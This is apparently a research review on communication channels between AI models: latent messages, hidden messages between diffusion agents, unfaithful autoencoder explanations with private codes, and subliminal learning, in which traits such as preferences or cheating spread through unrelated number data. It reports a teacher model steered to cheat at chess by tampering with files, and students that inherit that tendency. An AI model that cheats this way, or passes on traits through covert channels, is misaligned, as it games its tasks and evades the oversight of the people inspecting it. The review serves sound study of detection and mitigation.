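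A larger audit by Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five runs per condition. On GSM8K, the right content raised the 4B model's score by 1.52 points, with a 90% interval from 1.08 to 1.96. For the 8B model the effect was 0.00, with an interval from −0.98 to 0.98. In this audit, content still helped the smaller model, though by less than a third as much as in the smaller study, and the results do not support the reversal.

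On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with one it wrote itself, a difference whose interval includes zero. It benefited from content about the question but apparently did not need another agent to supply it. On MATH-500, the 8B model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00), which Zhang and Emu take as evidence that a separate agent can add value. But the sender's message was also 10 points better than no message, so the receiver's own message was no better than none. A message from a different problem was about 8 points better than none, so most of the sender's advantage did not depend on the message being about the right problem. All of this rests on 40 questions, where 10 points are four answers.

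### When the receiver needs the content

In these benchmarks, the receiver sees the whole question and can often solve it alone. Cheng and colleagues also built a task that the receiver cannot solve alone. The sender reads four facts, each linking an invented name to an invented signal word. The receiver reads only a question asking which of the four names goes with a certain word.

Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it received the right cache. With a cache containing four irrelevant facts, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, which is what guessing would give. With another example's cache, it was right only about 11% of the time, because nearly two thirds of its answers matched the other example's correct option.

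Another example's message is therefore not always a neutral substitute. The right cache was about 89 points better than another example's cache but only 76 points better than one with irrelevant facts. The 13-point difference is harm from the misleading message, and counting it as a benefit of the right cache would exaggerate that cache's value.

A channel can fail to deliver information even when the receiver needs it. In the same task, the trained link of Cache-to-Cache did not give reliably better results with the right message than with one from another example. The differences in three runs were 2.0, 0.6 and −1.8 points.

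### Which message arrives, and when

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, varied both the timing and content of messages. A *diffusion language model* starts with masked text and revises it over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so two such models can exchange messages while both answers are unfinished. Each message in the study was four vectors of 128 numbers, and the researchers trained only the networks that write and read the messages.

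The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a small model had to follow a chain of facts split between two agents. In the second, one agent knew which of ten slots to look up and the other had the table of codes, so the first had to send a request and the second had to reply. The third used QASC, a set of science questions with eight answer options, and gave each agent one of the two facts needed to answer.

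| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | – |
| Request and reply | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

On the science questions, the receiver's accuracy was 34.0 points higher with the right message than with another example's message (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2), so it clearly responded to the content. But communication improved its accuracy by only 8.2 points overall. In Zhang and Emu's terms, this is a loss of 25.8 points from a message about the wrong question plus a gain of 34.0 from the right content.

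It is less clear what that content was. The researchers trained the encoder to preserve the label of the correct answer, and always took the substitute message from a question with a different label. The message may therefore have indicated which of the eight options to choose and contained little of the fact behind it, but the results also fit a message that did contain the fact.

A more specific test was to change a fact in the sender's context and check whether the receiver gave the answer that the new fact implied. In the request-and-reply task, the receiver switched to the substituted code every time. In the chain task, it chose the newly implied answer 72.9% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, which could have many causes. It also comes closer to testing faithfulness. If a message accurately reports a teacher's mistake, the receiver should repeat that mistake,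 and here the receiver's answer followed what the sender had been given, whether or not it was correct.

Whether a single late message worked depended on the task. It failed in the request-and-reply task because the agent with the table did not know in time which code to look up. On the science questions, one late message beat four exchanges by 7.0 points (interval 4.4 to 9.6). Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages disturbed the agents while they were still working out what their own facts meant. But the two schedules differ in the number of exchanges as well as the timing. Testing a single early message would help separate the two explanations. If it did as well as the late one, the advantage would come from fewer interruptions.

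### What these tests leave open

The comparisons between messages measure only how the receiver responds to different messages, so they show whether it uses the content but not whether the content matches what the teacher knows. If two teachers with different Q-tables sent the same message, every comparison would give the same result for both, even though the message could not be fully faithful to both tables.

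The exaggerated value for the biased student would also pass, because the student does better with it than without a message, and could easily do better with it than with a message for another corridor. The same limit applies to the mismatched plans in the household tasks and the swapped messages in the robot experiment.

Measures of signalling involve the sender, but they show only that a message is related to some chosen variable. If a message always gave the opposite of the teacher's preferred action, that action could be inferred perfectly from it, so a researcher who looked only at mutual information would not notice the reversal.

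Conversely, a faithful message can appear worthless. If the receiver already knows everything in it, replacing it makes no difference. Messages for different examples may also share useful content, which the audit counts as an effect of receiving any message. In the mazes, students with the message for a random task still did slightly better than random walkers, probably because every message made them more likely to start by going up or right.

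### Decoding the message

A more direct test is to decode the message into something researchers can compare with the teacher's knowledge. In the mazes, the decoder produces a Q-table for this comparison. For language models, *natural language autoencoders* use ordinary text as the bottleneck. One network describes a hidden state in English, another tries to rebuild it from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

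Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the hidden state. A library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation between hidden states, but this figure measures how closely vectors match, not whether any sentence in the description is true.

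Another check is to edit the description and see whether the model's output changes. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, a description suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt a hidden state from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's own state. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the edited content can affect the output, but it does not settle whether the original state was a plan, as the description suggested, or something else that responds to the same change.

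*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested descriptions from a published autoencoder of this kind by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference when replaced. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share may be higher. Still, the score seems to depend mainly on the general topic, and a description can get many details wrong without scoring lower.

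In artificial texts where every fact was known, Dingeto found a worse problem. The two networks developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements because both networks had learned to use them as signals. With a decoder trained separately, the share of false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The objection about the biased student therefore applies in practice, since false statements can carry information between networks that trained together, and testing with a separately trained decoder exposes this.

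Better reconstruction may come with more false detail. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported claims. A decoder can also draw on its own knowledge. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target model's knowledge, and a common test task can be solved without access to the target's hidden states.

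The maze decoder could have the same problem, because it has learned what correct solutions look like. A faithful message differs from a correct one only when the teacher is wrong, and Wieczorek and colleagues used nearly perfect teachers. A direct test would change a teacher's values in one cell so that a wrong move looks best, encode the altered table, and decode the message with a decoder that wasn't used to train the encoder. If the decoded table contains the mistake, the message is faithful in this respect. If it doesn't, the channel has replaced the teacher's table with a more typical one, and its messages are faithful only when the teacher is right.

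## Wrong, degraded and unintended content in messages

The student can end up with content that differs from what the teacher knows about the task, even when the encoder represents the teacher's table accurately. The message may belong to another task, it may lose content when a student passes it on, or training data may carry an unintended trait.

### A message for another maze

In the maze experiment, misinformed students, which received the message for a random task, did significantly worse than informed students on the goals used in training. This held for all seven patterns of goals, in both familiar and new mazes. The misinformed students still did slightly better than the random walkers.

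Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that this comes from the preference all the messages share for going up or right at the start, which keeps students off the outer walls. This preference also gives students an advantage over the walker that never hits walls, because that walker keeps turning back. In an empty maze, the walker needs about 45 steps on average to reach the far corner, but the evaluation allows only 12. The misinformed student also benefits from overlapping routes, since a message for the far corner leads it through five other cells, any of which may hold the real goal.

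A student that beats a random walker may therefore have learned nothing about its task from the message, because it could do fairly well without one. For example, the fixed route right, up, right, down, right, up, up, left, up, right passes ten of the 15 possible goals in the empty maze within the time allowed. Over all 225 training tasks, including those where a wall cell blocks the route partway, it solves 105, or 47%.

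The misinformed student is a better baseline because it has the same habits as the informed one. But a wrong message can also do harm, as it did when language models received the cache for another question, so the informed student's lead may overstate the value of the right message. The main comparisons do not include a student trained from the start without messages, which would avoid both problems. It would learn habits that suit the mazes in general, and no message would mislead it.

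A better encoder would not prevent this kind of error, because the message accurately describes a different maze. The student would have to notice the mismatch itself. The maze student can't, because it sees only its coordinates and has no memory. It may therefore walk into the same wall repeatedly. A student with memory could discard the message after hitting a wall where the message implied a free path, and then fall back on something like the fixed route.

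### Sending the student's own values back

Wieczorek and colleagues also sent knowledge through the channel a second time. After a student had received a teacher's message for a maze, the researchers collected the student's outputs for the whole maze, encoded them with the same frozen encoder that had compressed the teacher's Q-values, and gave the student the resulting message. They compare this to the children's game of telephone, although the information goes round only once.

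The messages changed considerably. The table shows their total variation and, as in the earlier analysis, the share of it that lies between groups.

| | Messages from teachers' tables | Messages from students' tables |
|---|---|---|
| Share between wall positions | 0.655 | 0.033 |
| Share between goal locations | 0.342 | 0.776 |
| Total variation | 58 | 1,637 |

The goal's share grew, while the wall's share almost vanished, probably because the student's table reflects only what the student does with a message. The goal affects its moves nearly everywhere, but a wall cell affects them only on routes that would run into it. The teachers' tables also have four zeros at the wall cell, which reveal its position directly. The paper describes adding these zeros only for teachers, and if the students' tables lacked them, the encoder lost its clearest sign of the wall.

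However, the share of 0.033 probably exaggerates the loss. The variation between wall positions rose in absolute terms, from 38 to 54.5, but the variation between goals grew much more. The two shares now add up to only 0.81, so about a fifth of the variation depends on the particular combination of wall and goal, which also determines whether the agent needs a detour.

The jump in total variation suggests a second cause of the degradation, a mismatch of scale. The encoder was trained on the teachers' closely spaced Q-values, but the student's outputs have the larger gaps that softmax requires. The student's tables were therefore unlike any in the encoder's training data, and the resulting messages were spread about five times as widely as those the student was trained on. Some of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from lost information. Rescaling the student's outputs to the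 range of the teachers' Q-values before encoding them would show how much.

The next table counts the goal patterns for which informed students did significantly better than misinformed students or the wall-avoiding walker.

| Goals and mazes | Teacher's message: beats misinformed | Teacher's message: beats walker | Student's message: beats misinformed | Student's message: beats walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
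| Trained goals, familiar mazes | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Trained goals, new mazes | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Unseen goals, familiar mazes | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unseen goals, new mazes | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The degraded messages were still useful for familiar goals, but students no longer did better than the walker on unseen goals, except for one checkerboard pattern in familiar mazes. Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that students can no longer generalise to unseen goals, even for the checkerboards, where they had generalised well with the teachers' messages.

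The simplest remedy is to forward the original five numbers unchanged. By the data-processing inequality, encoding the student's table cannot add information about the maze that the first message lacked. Re-encoding makes sense only if the student has learned something new from its own experience, and in that case the encoder should be trained on students' tables too.

### The codes left out of the main figure

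These results leave out about 30% of the 25 codes that Wieczorek and colleagues trained. They kept a code in the analysis of re-sent messages only if the informed student's average on the trained tasks was higher than both the misinformed student's and the random walker's. They did not remove the excluded codes from the other experiments.

This makes the results on trained goals partly circular, because the researchers selected the codes by nearly the same comparison that the figure reports. The significance tests apply to codes that had already passed this selection, so they don't show how a newly trained code would perform. The selection affects the results on unseen goals and new mazes less directly, but a code that does well on the trained tasks probably has an advantage there too.

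Wieczorek and colleagues justify the exclusion by analogy with evolution, in which languages that harm their users die out. A designer could test several codes and discard the bad ones, but a fair evaluation of that procedure would select codes on one set of tasks and measure them on another. Without selection, the main finding would be that re-sending fails outright for roughly three codes in ten.

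A supplement also gives the results for the full set. The informed student's performance fell in every scenario, but wherever it had been ahead of the misinformed student or the random walker, it stayed ahead. The selection alone therefore does not explain the surviving information. However, this comparison covers only the order of the averages, and a small lead could persist without remaining statistically significant.

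### Chains of human learners

Experiments with people show that repeated transmission doesn't have to make a code worse. In *iterated learning*, each person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it in the same way, as children learn a language from parents who once learned it from theirs. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes an influential experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues. They made up 27 random strings as names for 27 moving figures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three patterns of motion. The first participant learned the names and then typed them in for a selection of figures. Each later participant learned from the previous one's answers, including the mistakes.

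According to the review *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, changes survive in such a chain to the extent that later learners can learn them, so the language becomes easier to learn over time. Ease of learning alone could produce a useless language, since a single word for everything is the easiest to learn. Communication counteracts this because participants need different words for the things they have to identify for each other. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* reports that languages become easier to learn and more systematic when people both pass them on and use them to communicate.

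The maze loop lacks what drives this improvement. The encoder and the student are both frozen, so neither learns the degraded code afresh, and being easier to learn doesn't make a change more likely to survive. The chain experiments that *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* reanalyses are closer to a game of telephone, though every participant was still a new learner. Participants watched lights flash in four colours, repeated the sequence from memory, and passed their version on to the next person.

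A closer equivalent would be to train a new encoder and student on each student's tables, for several generations. The code might then become more regular, as human languages do, but it would not necessarily stay faithful to the first teacher. Whatever is easy to learn is more likely to be passed on, so a simple account of the maze could spread even if it were false.

### How a number sequence can carry a preference

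In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats and to think about them all the time, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
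2. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. Train a student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters on numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers before training and in 91.1% afterwards. A control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose it in 2.9%, so training on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

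The effect can depend heavily on the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and the training method. Nief and colleagues found that a student trained with one system prompt mostly lost the preference when tested with another. With Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, a student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the test used a different prompt or none, the figure never exceeded 19.9%. They also found no transfer when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), and concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion was too broad, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later transferred preferences while training all the weights of a smaller model.

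### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Suppose that acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the unrelated data change with the weights. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference shifts the student's weights by

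step = ε · JᵀJΔ

where ε is a small positive number. To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

Δ · step = ε · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher's change or, at worst, not at all. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference in outputs comes from the different starting points, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines longer training. Li and colleagues found that each step then helps only weakly and irregularly, but the effect adds up.

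A small image classifier shows the role of the starting weights most clearly. Li and colleagues gave it ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no purpose. They trained the teacher only on digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's extra outputs.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
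| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same starting weights, but only the layer for the extra outputs learns | 8.4% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The student learned to recognise digits without seeing any, but only if it started from the teacher's weights and could change the layers that both sets of outputs share.

Large models are less clear-cut. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. For small language models of the Pythia family, they found:

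| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but without them the effect is usually tiny. The small effects are real, because far more students came out above every control than chance alone would produce.

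Accidental connections in the weights may explain why a preference for cats affects numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested this by adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. The noise should create more such connections, and it made the transfer substantially stronger. A different random network would have different connections, which fits the weak transfer between models.

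### From preferences to skills

Early experiments transferred simple traits, such as a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*, nearly always using the same base model for teacher and student.

In one experiment, the teacher learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The student trained only on number sequences and answered in French in 23.5% of such cases and never otherwise. In another, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game by tampering with the files. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got better at counting letters in a text, with accuracy rising from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

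The hardest test was to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task no model could have known beforehand. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in these outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The researchers had removed all digits from the word lists and general answers on which the student trained.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the finding to transfer between modalities, meaning different types of data such as text and images.

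### How this differs from a learned message

A maze message is an input that selects a policy for one episode without changing the student's weights. The number sequences are training data, and the change they make to the weights remains after the data is gone. The maze encoder was trained to convey the teacher's table, whereas nobody trained a model to put the preference into the number sequences. The maze students learned by reaching goals, not by reproducing a teacher's outputs, so the argument about the direction of training does not apply to them.

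It can apply to policy distillation, where the student imitates the teacher's outputs. But strong transfer is less likely when the student has a different architecture, like the small Atari students of Rusu and colleagues, because the student and teacher cannot share starting weights.

Latent messages between copies of one language model might be more likely to carry unintended traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student mostly learns a *steering vector*, a fixed vector that produces the trait when added to a model's internal states. Latent messages consist of such states, so a sender with a strong preference might pass the vector on directly, even to a receiver whose weights never change. These experiments don't test this. The steering vector explanation is also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that a steering vector matched their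 student on ordinary inputs to the random network but did much worse on inputs between the whole numbers used in training.

### Would a narrower channel stop it?

Compressing a message probably won't keep out a simple unintended trait, because a preference takes so little information. Naming one of a hundred animals takes less than 7 bits, while an answer of ten three-digit numbers can hold about 100 bits, and 10,000 such answers can hold about a million. Even if each answer reveals very little about the preference, the student can accumulate the evidence over its training.

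Li and colleagues tested narrowing directly by training students to match only a few randomly chosen numbers from their cat-loving teacher's hidden states, which had 3,584 numbers each.

| Numbers matched | Students' answers choosing the cat |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 88% |
| 2 to 5 | 50–63% |
| 1 | about 6% |

The teacher itself chose the cat 90.1% of the time, so cutting the channel to less than 0.15% of its width left more than half of the preference intact. Only narrowing the channel to a single number nearly stopped the transfer, and a channel that narrow would rarely have room for the intended content. In the digit experiment, accuracy also rose steeply between one and about five extra outputs and then levelled off.

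These channels kept numbers chosen at random, while an autoencoder learns what to keep. A learned bottleneck might drop a faint preference for the same reason it drops rare behaviours. It might equally keep the preference if that helps reconstruction. The evidence from random selection doesn't show which would happen.

Narrowing the message does more to block complex traits. When Dubiński and colleagues let the student see only the words the teacher chose, instead of the probabilities of its 32 most likely options, the student learned nothing about the random network except the format of the answers. The French rule still transferred, but it took 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* makes the same distinction and describes transfer as unsurprising when the student sees the full probabilities.

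Which information the channel omits can matter more than how much it omits. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for only its few most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of 50,304. A preference for bears transferred most strongly with 5 to 30 tokens, and less strongly with the whole vocabulary. Removing 43 animal names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, possibly through other words related to animals.

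### Removing what nobody meant to send

Removing suspicious words from the training text is not enough, since the number sequences contain none. Rewording is not reliable either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits transferred through faithfully paraphrased text, and even through text that contradicted them. Shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in several larger models. But in the Pythia models of Tang and colleagues, students kept 40% to 92% of the effect when they trained on random numbers that matched the teacher's answers only in how often each number occurred.

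Other remedies change the training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning* focuses on penalising the student for moving far from its original output probabilities. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) limits how far the student's internal states drift in the direction associated with the trait, and reports that this suppresses the transfer while preserving task performance. Such a limit presumably requires designers to know which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead identifies acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

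A simpler protection is to use a different base model for the student. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters, the student's accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. The protection is weaker if the student receives the teacher's full probabilities. With this information, Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.
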